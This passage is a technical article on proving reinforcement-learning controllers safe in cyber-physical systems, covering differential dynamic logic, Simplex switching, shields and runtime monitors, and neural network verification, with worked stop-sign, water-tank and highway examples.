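# Proving learning agents safe in cyber-physical systems as the agents grow more capable

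## Learning agents in physical systems and what a safety proof says about them

In a cyber-physical system, software controls a physical process, such as motion. Examples include cars with automatic braking, trains, drones and aircraft with collision-avoidance equipment. Many times a second, the software reads sensors, computes a command and sends it to the brakes or motors. Between commands, the machine moves according to the laws of physics. Engineers call the physical part the plant and describe it with differential equations. Traditionally they wrote the controller, the software that chooses the commands, by hand, but in a growing number of systems it is a learning agent, whose behaviour comes from training.

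A mistake in a cyber-physical system can injure people, and developers of hand-written controllers have an established way to rule out whole classes of mistakes. They write a mathematical model of the software and the plant together, state what must never happen, and prove that it never happens in the model. A computer can check the proof. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list adaptive cruise control, the European Train Control System, quadcopters and proposed protocols for aircraft collision avoidance among the cases where researchers have done this. Researchers disagree about whether the method carries over to agents that learn, and whether the guarantee survives as those agents grow more capable. Some apply the proof to a guard that restricts the agent's actions. Others try to prove properties of the trained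 network, or shape the training so that a proof becomes possible, and still others expect most of the assurance to come from testing.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles, drones and robots that now incorporate large language models and related models that also take in images and produce actions. It argues that a strong benchmark score for one of these models does not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly or fails safely in unfamiliar conditions. Information passes from the sensors through perception and planning to the motors, and some of it can be lost between any two stages.

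### Reinforcement learning and its averages

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents as a framework for making decisions in sequence, under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. The agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The value of a policy in state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

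V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Training searches for a policy with the highest value. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The algorithm tries actions, observes the outcomes and adjusts the network. Favourable outcomes make an action more likely, and unfavourable ones make it less likely (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

One example is an agent that drives a car and must stop it at a stop sign. The state could be the car's speed and its distance from the sign, and the actions could be accelerating and braking. The designer might give points for a quick approach, deduct some for harsh braking, and deduct many more for crossing the line. Early in training the agent crosses the line often, because that is how it gathers information. Learning a policy this way can take millions of unsafe actions, according to *Verifiably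 Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020).

Training optimises a policy's average score, so it can favour a policy that is occasionally unsafe. Suppose that crossing the line carries a penalty of 1,000 points and that a policy which brakes late crosses it once in 1,000 approaches. The crossings lower its score by an average of one point per approach. If braking late saves time worth two points per approach, the late-braking policy has the higher value, and training will move towards it. The designer can raise the penalty, but Hunt and colleagues doubt that anyone can tune a reward to the correct trade-off between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency. The agent also gets little training data from states it seldom visits, so the network's behaviour there depends mostly on what it learned in other states.

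Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show how rare the failures can be. They trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it still fell in about one episode in 110,000. At that rate, 10,000 random test episodes would include no falls about nine times out of ten. Showing by random trials that a failure rate is below one in N takes at least N trials, so a carmaker would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident of fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. The humanoid agent is old by now, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent, and testing takes longer as agents improve because their failures become rarer.

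One common remedy is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a threshold (*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, 2025). If a collision costs 1 and the threshold is 0.01, a policy that collides once in every hundred runs on average satisfies the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a constraint of this type and states that the bound applies to the expected cost and does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

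### Hybrid programs and the logic for reasoning about them

A safety proof has to cover every run of the system, so the developer needs a language that can describe both control decisions and physical motion. Hybrid programs do this with few constructs. They are small programs that combine discrete steps with differential equations.

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | gives x the value of e |
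| `x := *` | gives x an arbitrary real value |
| `?Q` | continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | follows the differential equation for any length of time for which Q stays true |
| `α ∪ β` | runs either α or β |
| `α; β` | runs α and then β |
| `α*` | repeats α any number of times, including none |

Several of these constructs are nondeterministic, meaning that they don't specify which branch runs, how long the motion lasts, or how often the loop repeats. Platzer gives two reasons for this. First, nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do. Second, a designer who knows what the controller will do may still prefer a less specific model, because it is easier to reason about.

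Differential dynamic logic, dL for short, is the logic for stating and proving what holds after the runs of a hybrid program. The formula `[α]P` means that P is true after every possible run of α. A typical safety claim has this form:

`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

The formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the initial condition, the safety condition holds however many times the controller acts and the plant moves in response. The star places no limit on the number of these cycles, so a proof of the formula covers drives of any length. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks such proofs and automates parts of them.

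Requiring safety in every possible run is much stronger than requiring it in nearly every run. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, defend the stronger requirement with the example of a disturbance that has a probability of only 5 percent. The designer cannot ignore it, since it may well occur at some point in a long drive. If it occurs with that probability in each control cycle, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding it for 100 cycles (ten seconds at ten cycles a second) is 0.6 percent.

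The number of control cycles is unlimited, so the proof uses induction. The developer looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and after every cycle. The proof must show that the initial condition implies the invariant, that one pass through the controller and plant preserves it, and that it implies safety. Finding the invariant usually takes insight into the design. Fulton and Platzer note that no algorithm can decide formulas of this kind for arbitrary control programs and differential equations. Developers therefore combine manual work with heuristic automation.

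### A car approaching a stop sign

Fulton and colleagues use the stop sign as their teaching example, and it is small enough to work through completely. The car is at position x, the sign at m, and the speed is v. In each control cycle the controller picks one of two accelerations: −b, which is full braking, or A, which is full acceleration. After that it may have to wait up to ε seconds before it can choose again, so ε acts as a reaction time. The whole claim reads:

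```
v² ≤ 2b(m−x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →
[ { { a := −b  ∪  ?(2b(m−x) ≥ v² + (A+b)(Aε² + 2εv)); a := A };
    t := 0;
    { x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
  }* ]  x ≤ m
```

The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the test after the question mark, called the guard, succeeds. The guard follows from school physics.

A car that brakes at rate b from speed v needs v/b seconds to stop and travels at an average speed of v/2 while it does so, which gives a braking distance of v²/2b. Now suppose that it accelerates first. In the worst case the controller gets its next chance to brake only after ε seconds. By then the car has covered vε + Aε²/2 and has reached the speed v + Aε, from which it needs a further (v + Aε)²/2b to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe if

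m − x ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b

Multiply both sides by 2b and expand the square. The right-hand side becomes v² + 2bvε + 2Aεv + bAε² + A²ε². The two terms with εv combine to (A+b)·2εv and the two with ε² to (A+b)·Aε², and the result is the guard in the program:

2b(m−x) ≥ v² + (A+b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same model for a train that must stop before the end of the track section the dispatcher has cleared for it. They keep the guard in its first form, the distance travelled in one cycle plus the braking distance.

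Some numbers show what the guard demands. Let the car travel at 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and A = 2 m/s².

| Reaction time ε | Distance in one cycle | Braking distance afterwards | Room needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 s | 0.30 m | 10.12 m | 10.42 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.01 m | 10.40 m | 11.41 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.25 m | 12.10 m | 17.35 m |

If the car brakes at once, it stops in 10 m. With a reaction time of 0.1 s it needs 11.41 m of free road before it may accelerate, and with 0.5 s it needs 17.35 m with the same brakes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives 0.03 s as the default maximum step in the controller of Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles. A reaction time of 0.03 s adds less than half a metre to the 10 m.

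The invariant for the proof is v² ≤ 2b(m−x), together with v ≥ 0. It means that the car could still stop in time if it braked from now on. The initial condition includes the invariant, so the first task needs no work. For the last task, v² is never negative and b is positive, so the invariant implies that m − x cannot be negative, and therefore x ≤ m.

Only the middle task, one pass through the loop, takes some calculation. If the car brakes for t seconds, v² and 2b(m−x) both fall by 2bvt − b²t², so the inequality still holds. If the car accelerates for t seconds, the inequality still holds if 2b(m−x) ≥ v² + (A+b)(At² + 2tv), where x and v are the values at the start of the cycle. This is the guard with t in place of ε. Its right-hand side grows with t, and t never exceeds ε, so a car that passes the guard is safe throughout the cycle, which completes the proof. Fulton and colleagues' caption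 for the example gives the guarantee as x < m, but the formula also allows the car to stop exactly at the sign.

The same method can handle some uncertainty about the car. Fulton and Platzer add a bounded disturbance to the acceleration and define the guard for the worst value, both while the car speeds up and while it brakes. With a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.1 s, the guard requires 14.28 m for the car from the table, instead of 11.41 m. This is usually more than the car needs, since the worst disturbance seldom occurs.

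### The room left for learning

The formula allows the car to accelerate when the guard holds but does not require it to, and the proof covers every way of choosing between the two branches. The car is therefore safe whether it always accelerates when allowed, chooses at random, or brakes immediately and stays stopped. Staying stopped is safe because the formula requires only that the car not pass the sign, and does not require it to get anywhere. A developer who also wants progress has to state and prove it separately, as Ishii does for a vehicle that must reach a point on its planned path.

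Hunt and colleagues give a version with more freedom, in which the controller may pick any acceleration a between full braking and A as long as the guard holds with a in place of A. Without their allowance for perception error, the car at 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s may pick any acceleration in that range when it is 17.35 m or more from the sign. At 15 m it may hold its speed or slow down. At 12.5 m it must brake at 2.34 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m it must brake fully.

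Such a description, which gives all the actions that the proof shows to be safe in each state, is called a control envelope. The aim of *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) is to characterise all the correct strategies, which is harder than finding a single one for an ordinary controller, but more useful for a learning agent. At 15 m from the sign, coasting, gentle braking and hard braking are all safe. The proof does not determine which is best. That depends on passengers, energy and the timetable, and an agent can learn to make the choice. Feng and colleagues suggest speed, energy efficiency and comfort as goals for their train. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) similarly notes that constant braking would be safe, but a network may learn to balance braking against secondary objectives. To keep the agent within the envelope, the developer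 can add a controller monitor, a formula that the system evaluates before it carries out a proposed action.

The model's vagueness thus leaves room for the agent to learn. Platzer illustrates this with a bouncing ball. In his program for the ball, every choice has only one possible outcome, so an agent would have nothing to learn. If a ping-pong paddle replaces the floor, the agent has to decide how hard to hit. The controller in the proof is therefore very different from the policy that the agent learns. The controller describes which actions are safe and does not include the reward.

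### Three ways an agent can grow

"More capable" can mean several things, and they put different strains on a proof.

If the stop-sign car's network grows from a few hundred weights to a few billion while its job stays the same, the envelope does not change, because the weights never appear in it. A policy's size does affect a proof that covers the policy itself. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, takes its advice from a policy that engineers computed as the solution of a Markov decision process. Writing that policy out as a hybrid program would have produced about half a trillion cases, by Platzer's account, so the verification team separated the policy from the general proof of safety. Even with an envelope, a large network has a practical drawback, since it takes time to compute its answer, and in the stop-sign car a longer ε means the car needs more distance.

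A harder task or environment, such as one where the car must also steer, deal with other traffic and drive on a hill, requires changes to the model itself, along with the invariant and the guard. Ishii's vehicle already has four state variables and equations with sines, cosines and tangents, whose properties are difficult to prove in KeYmaera X. He proves them for a simpler model that measures everything relative to the vehicle and replaces the details of the control law with an open choice of curvature and acceleration. When Feng and colleagues put their train on a track of unknown slope, the guard grows to several nested braking distances. Fulton and Platzer place two further layers above this low-level control, one that plans a manoeuvre such as a left turn and one that decides which manoeuvre to make. An agent that takes over those decisions needs a proof that covers many more situations,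 even if its network is small.

Some agents keep learning after a safety proof is complete. A proof about a safety envelope still holds as long as the system checks every action against the envelope, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses actions. But a proof about a particular set of weights no longer applies once training changes them. Statistical evidence has a similar weakness. Fulton and colleagues point out that under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification must trigger a complete recertification. They cite the fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber's test car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is safe because its predecessor was.

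### What existing proofs take for granted

These safety proofs are about a model of the system. Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions that connect such proofs to real machines, and they think all three fail in autonomous systems.

The proofs assume that the relevant state of the world is known. In the stop-sign formula, m is a given number, but a real car must work out from camera images where to stop. Proofs for ground robots typically allow some error in obstacle positions, but they need a bound on that error, and somebody has to justify the bound. Hunt and colleagues, who use a trained object detector to supply the positions, assume that its error never exceeds a fixed distance.

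They also assume that the designer has modelled the behaviour of every agent, both the controlled vehicle and everyone else on the road. The model may be vague, for example by letting the car ahead do anything between full braking and full acceleration, but it must be complete. The formula above does not include a cyclist who swerves between the car and the sign, so the proof does not guarantee that cyclist's safety.

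Safety proofs also assume that the physics is accurate enough to predict how each action affects the quantities that matter for safety. Platzer points out that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again does not make any car safer. Smaller errors matter too. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the guard lets the car accelerate when it is 17.35 m from the sign. Half a second later, the car is travelling at 11 m/s with 12.1 m to go. It now needs 15.1 m to stop, so it comes to rest 3 m past the sign.

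## The case for proving a guard around the agent

A single proof of the stop-sign guard works for networks of any size because it doesn't involve their weights. This is the main appeal for people who want to put the proof around the agent. They only have to check whether the proof covers the action the agent proposes, without explaining why the agent proposed it.

The argument rests on four premises:

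1. The proof shows that every action in the control envelope is safe.
2. The monitor accepts an action only if it lies in the envelope.
3. The agent can move the machine only through the monitor.
4. In every state that the machine can reach under these rules, some safe action remains, which can serve as a fallback when the monitor rejects the agent's proposal.

If all four hold, the machine is safe with any agent, because each cycle preserves the invariant whatever proposed the action.

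### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies this argument with two complete controllers. An advanced controller, here the network, normally drives the car. A trusted controller, simple enough to verify, takes over before the advanced one can do harm. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* cites a 2001 article by Sha for the design. Engineers often call Simplex and related arrangements runtime assurance.

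For the stop-sign car, the trusted controller can be full braking. In each control cycle, a switch computes the worst state the car could reach before the next check and tests whether full braking from that state would still stop the car before the sign. If it would, the network keeps control; otherwise, the trusted controller brakes. The trusted controller can be crude because it only has to stop the car in time.

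A switch that looks only at position and speed has to allow for the worst command the network might send, which is full acceleration. At 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s, it takes control from the network once the car is closer than 17.35 m to the sign. A monitor that also looks at the proposed action would let the network coast until 15 m. The developer must also decide when the network gets control back. In this example, the guard holds again after half a second of braking, so without a further rule the switch would let the network accelerate and then have to brake again half a second later.

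### Shields from a safety game

In a Simplex design, somebody has to work out the switching rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) instead uses an algorithm to compute which actions are safe, and a component called a shield enforces the result. The developer supplies a safety requirement and an abstraction of the environment. The requirement is written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. The abstraction is a coarse, finite-state model that must allow for everything the real environment can do.

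Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

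The algorithm turns the requirement and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the controller. In each round, the environment picks a water level that the abstraction allows, and then the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. To find the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, the algorithm starts with all the safe states. It removes each state where the environment can make a move that leaves the controller with no action leading to a remaining state. Removing a state can mean that others must be removed too, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are none left to remove. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a remaining state.

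For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. Under the three-second rule, the level can rise by 6 litres before the controller may close an open valve, if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can rise to 99, but from 94 it can reach 100, and the tank overflows. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

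Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the requirement and always leaves at least one action available, as long as the abstraction is correct. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield may still block an action that would be harmless in the real tank, because the abstraction also fits tanks where that action could lead to a violation.

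A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice, then passes it to the machine if it is safe or replaces it if it is not. The post-posed version works even with a policy whose training is finished, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the trainer can penalize the agent for proposing that action or credit the action with the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even with penalties, the final policy may still propose them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

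With either placement, the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so a reinforcement learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on such processes still converges. This generally requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. A post-posed shield must also choose its replacement actions according to fixed probabilities.

### Monitors derived from a dL proof

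A finite abstraction suits a water tank better than a car, whose position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents Justified Speculative Control (JSC), a method that starts from a dL proof instead and so keeps the differential equations in the model. JSC relies on ModelPlex, a procedure in KeYmaera X that converts a proved formula into monitors and proves the conversion correct.

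A controller monitor compares the values of the variables before and after a control decision. For the stop-sign car, with a plus sign marking the values after the decision and the constants left out, it comes to:

```
x⁺ = x ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧
( a⁺ = −b  ∨  ( a⁺ = A ∧ 2b(m−x) ≥ v² + (A+b)(Aε² + 2εv) ) )
```

The first line requires that the decision reset the clock and leave position and speed unchanged, since software can't move a car by assigning it a new position. The second line restates the program's two choices, including the guard. The proof has already dealt with the loop and the differential equations, so only arithmetic on measured numbers is left. Mitsch points out that evaluating such formulas while the system runs requires little computation, so the guard takes little time from the network.

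In each cycle of JSC, a model monitor checks whether the motion since the last decision agrees with the model's differential equations. If it does, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts in the current state, using whatever rule its learning algorithm uses. The car then moves, and the agent learns from the reward. If the motion disagrees with the model, the agent may choose any action, and the guarantee no longer applies.

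The safety theorem for JSC has three conditions. The formula `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe` must be valid. Learning must begin in a state that satisfies `init`. The model must also be accurate, meaning that whenever `ctrl` permits an action in a state, that action takes the real environment to a state that `plant` can also reach. If all three hold, every state that the agent visits during training satisfies `safe`. The theorem extends to the finished policy if the developer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe.

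The proof is short once the monitors are correct. Each accepted action is a possible run of `ctrl`, and by the accuracy condition the motion that follows is a possible run of `plant`. The whole training history is therefore one run of the loop in the formula, and the formula covers every run. The model can be accurate without predicting the motion exactly. If it allows any braking between 4 and 6 m/s², the real brakes only have to stay in that range. The theorem makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, so it holds for an agent of any size.

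### The premises on a highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies these methods to the ABZ 2025 case study, a shared challenge problem. A neural network drives a car in a single lane by choosing in each cycle to brake, idle or accelerate. The dL model has one other car, which may change its acceleration at any moment within its physical limits. The network's car must react at least every T seconds, and the model assumes only a minimum braking force for it.

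When the network's car is behind the other, the envelope compares where the two cars would stop. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind only as hard as it is guaranteed to. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s, the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 5 m/s², and the car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s². The car behind needs 90 m to stop and the car in front needs 56.25 m, so the gap between the bumpers must exceed 33.75 m even if the car behind brakes at once. If it holds its speed for half a second first, it needs 15 m more.

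The first premise, that the envelope is safe, is well supported here. KeYmaera X checked the proof for this case in about 15 seconds and some 21,000 steps, and the result holds for any parameter values and any length of trip. However, the result is about the model, which has only two cars.

For the second premise, ModelPlex proves that an accepted action lies in the envelope. Its monitors may reject safe actions, because some derivations replace a condition with a stricter one. Ordinary program code can introduce other errors, such as rounding a number in the wrong direction. The VeriPhy tool chain addresses this by generating monitor code with verified machine arithmetic. For their experiments, Prebet and colleagues used a Python version of the approach, which lacks that guarantee.

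The third premise is easier to violate than it looks. In the simulator's default configuration, the network's "brake" command lowers a target speed by one step, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the target is 20 m/s, "braking" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up, so a monitor that approved the command as braking would have approved an acceleration. Prebet and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the agents' code and configuration, and trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly. The guard also has to issue the fallback command itself if a large network takes longer than T to answer, because the proof assumes a decision at least once every T.

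The fourth premise depends most on the application. A shield computed from a safety game satisfies it by construction, since every state it allows has a safe continuation. The program listing for JSC assumes that the monitor always accepts at least one action. The theorem also allows for the case in which the monitor accepts none, but the learning process then ends and the theorem covers only the states up to that point, whereas a car at 30 m/s would keep moving. On the highway, the fallback is to brake when the other car is in front and to accelerate when it is behind. The model does not cover traffic both in front and behind, where moving away from one car means moving towards the other and either car may behave as badly as possible.

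### What the highway study measured

The newly trained network earned an average reward of 17.63 in the simulator's ordinary traffic, where cars in front rarely brake hard. Prebet and colleagues then made the car in front perform emergency stops and limited the network's car to its guaranteed braking force. They ran each controller 1,000 times, always starting from a state where the invariant held, so a crash was avoidable.

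| Controller, with the front car braking hard | Average reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 5.44 ± 1.27 | 99.6% |
| Network with a VeriPhy monitor | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 0% |
| Network with a JSC shield | 16.47 ± 0.05 | 0% |

The VeriPhy monitor checks only the network's chosen action and overrides it with braking if necessary. The JSC shield takes the permitted action that the network rates highest, so it can use the network's second choice. The two cars earned the same rewards, but the shielded car idled in 6.3 percent of the time steps and the monitored car never idled. In ordinary traffic, too, the shielded network matched the best reward without a crash.

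The simulator departed from the dL model so often that the full model monitor would have switched JSC off in most states, so Prebet and colleagues reduced the monitor to a check that the invariant held. The theorem's accuracy condition was therefore not met, and the zero for JSC in the table is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

They also used the monitor formula to check, without running the network in traffic, whether any state inside the invariant leads it to choose an action that the monitor would reject. NCubeV, a network verification tool that can handle such polynomial formulas, took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 with a hard-braking car in front. Braking in time would have prevented all the crashes in ordinary traffic.

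They then trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons. This time most training runs began in states where a crash was avoidable, and in every control round each surrounding car had a 15 percent chance of starting an emergency stop. The network completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash and with a reward of 16.08. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, which led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. A small share of these were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps. This second network matters more than the first in deciding whether to use a guard, because its test runs gave no reason to add a monitor, yet without one it could have crashed in thousands of situations.

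### Reward and learning speed

Whether a guard hurts the agent's performance depends on how often the agent tries something that the envelope excludes. This happens often early in training, when the guard tends to help. Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with and without shields in four settings: robots on small grids, a car circling a block, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. The shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. For the tank, the shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it considerably sooner.

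The *Seaquest* experiment comes closest to testing the claim about agents of any size. The agent is a deep network that steers a submarine from screen images. The shield tracks only depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board, and makes the submarine surface before the oxygen runs out. With the shield, the network scored the same as without it and broke no rules. However, the shield took its inputs from the simulator's internal state rather than from the screen, and a real vehicle has no such source.

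The shield's design affects how much reward the agent earns. On one grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones found the best route. The other shielded agents settled for a worse one. On the other grid, an unshielded agent that was heavily penalized for violations never earned as much reward as the others.

Fulton and Platzer's 2018 experiment had less flattering results. They trained a car to follow another using Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. They then ran each learned policy from the 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, and counted how often the car crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the leader, or followed steadily.

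| Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: lost leader | JSC: steady | Unguarded: crash | Unguarded: lost leader | Unguarded: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The guard eliminated the crashes, as the theorem predicts. It also helped the agent follow steadily from more starting states, 473 compared with 72 for the unguarded agent after the longest training. But 473 is under 4 percent of the total, and from nearly all the other states the guarded car lost its leader. According to the paper's text, this happened less often with JSC than with ordinary learning, but the paper's own figures show it happening more than five times as often. The unguarded agent still crashed from four in five starting states. Since neither agent had learned the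 task, the experiment can't show how much a guard would hinder a competent one.

Newer experiments also show that shields help early in training. Many recent shields are probabilistic, meaning that they allow a small risk of violation, up to a threshold the developer sets. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without such shields in two grid worlds, averaging over five runs. In the first, the agent has to avoid slipping into lava. Shielded agents reached a high reward early with few violations, while the unshielded agent ended with a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the second, an adversary chases the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low throughout.

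Part of this gain comes from how the tasks define reward. In the lava world, the agent loses a point when it slips, so a component that prevents slipping directly raises the reward. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every unsafe state in the four benchmarks also carries a negative reward. When the reward doesn't include safety, a guard lacks this advantage, and its restrictions can only lower the best achievable score.

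### Blocked actions, interventions and the goal

Critics of guards object to these restrictions. Mitsch writes that shielding limits optimisation to options that engineers have designed and verified in advance, and that extensive interference from monitors and fallback controllers is undesirable. A safe agent may also fail to do its task. Like the stop-sign car that stays stopped, a follower car that always increases its distance from the car ahead satisfies Fulton and Platzer's model.

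The evidence for this is strongest where the guard has little information. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* studies agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded data. Shields significantly improved the average of the worst 1 percent of outcomes, but with small datasets the shielded agents learned policies that avoided every unsafe state and never reached the goal. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its shield from a model estimated from samples. With too few samples, the model was so uncertain that no shield could meet the required safety probability, so there was no shield to test.

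Defenders can reply that the excess caution comes from the model, and that a better model reduces it. In the example of the two highway cars, the car behind needed a gap of 48.75 m to hold its speed for half a second. If the developer could establish that the car in front also brakes at no more than 5 m/s², the two stopping distances would cancel out, and 15 m would be enough. Only the number in the envelope's formula would change. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-estimates the model as data comes in during training and updates the shield from it. Algorithms that search for the widest safe envelope address the same problem through the controller.

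Researchers have also begun to measure how much freedom a guard leaves the agent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports the share of actions each shield allows alongside the safety it achieves, and singles out the safe shields that allow the most. A low share does not prove a shield is too strict. Mitsch describes a related difficulty with agents that learn to predict how well an action will turn out. When a prediction disagrees with the envelope, either the agent is too optimistic or the envelope is too cautious, and how to tell which is an open problem.

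Some of the blocked actions are ones the guard is meant to block. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives the example of an agent that accepts a small risk of collision to avoid a long and expensive detour. The shortcut has a higher expected reward, so a shield that forbids it lowers the agent's score. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the developer meant the reward or the safety requirement to take priority in such cases.

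How often a guard intervenes depends partly on where it is placed. An agent that chooses from a list of permitted actions never has a decision overruled, and it learns within its limits from the start. Interventions are more frequent when a monitor is added to a policy trained without it, as in the VeriPhy version of the highway car. Mitsch's remedy is to make the monitor part of the reward, so that the agent learns to stay inside the envelope and the guard seldom has to act.

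A guard can sometimes enforce progress towards a goal as well. The shields in *Compositional shield synthesis* ensure that the agent eventually reaches its goal states with probability one, but they don't limit the number of steps. A car could wait a very long time before crossing a junction and still satisfy this guarantee. Proving a stronger guarantee requires either a finite sequence of control choices that reaches the goal or a quantity that measures progress towards it. Mitsch suggests giving the agent such a sequence as an example to imitate, and rewarding it for reaching the goal faster than the proof requires.

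## The case for proving the trained network itself

Some researchers want to prove, before anyone puts a network into a machine, that it will never propose an action outside the control envelope. The machine would then need no monitor to overrule the network during operation, and no fallback controller. This matters most where nobody has a good fallback. Full braking works for the stop-sign car, but Prebet and colleagues note that other applications have no obvious equivalent.

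Attempting the proof also reveals faults before deployment. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. It flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but a verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. Only certain sequences of gusts expose the danger, and the simulator almost never produced them because it drew gusts uniformly at random.

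A developer who knows about such faults can retrain the network. In the same paper, a cruise-control network chose unsafe actions on about 3 percent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13 percent of the new training runs in the unsafe regions that the verifier had found. After two rounds of retraining, the verifier could certify the network everywhere except at very small distances from the car in front, where an emergency braking controller can take over. A proof of the network can therefore limit the need for a guard to a small part of the state space.

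The drawback is that the developer has to analyse the network itself. The proof has to cover the network's output in every state the machine can reach, whereas a guard checks one proposed action in one state.

### Open-loop verification

A tiny network for the stop-sign car shows what a verifier does. It has two neurons of the most common type, the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With d for the distance to the sign in metres, the network sets the acceleration to

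a = −5 + ReLU(d−12) − ReLU(d−19)

The car brakes fully within 12 m of the sign and accelerates at 2 m/s² beyond 19 m. Between 12 and 19 m, it brakes less the farther it is from the sign, and then begins to accelerate.

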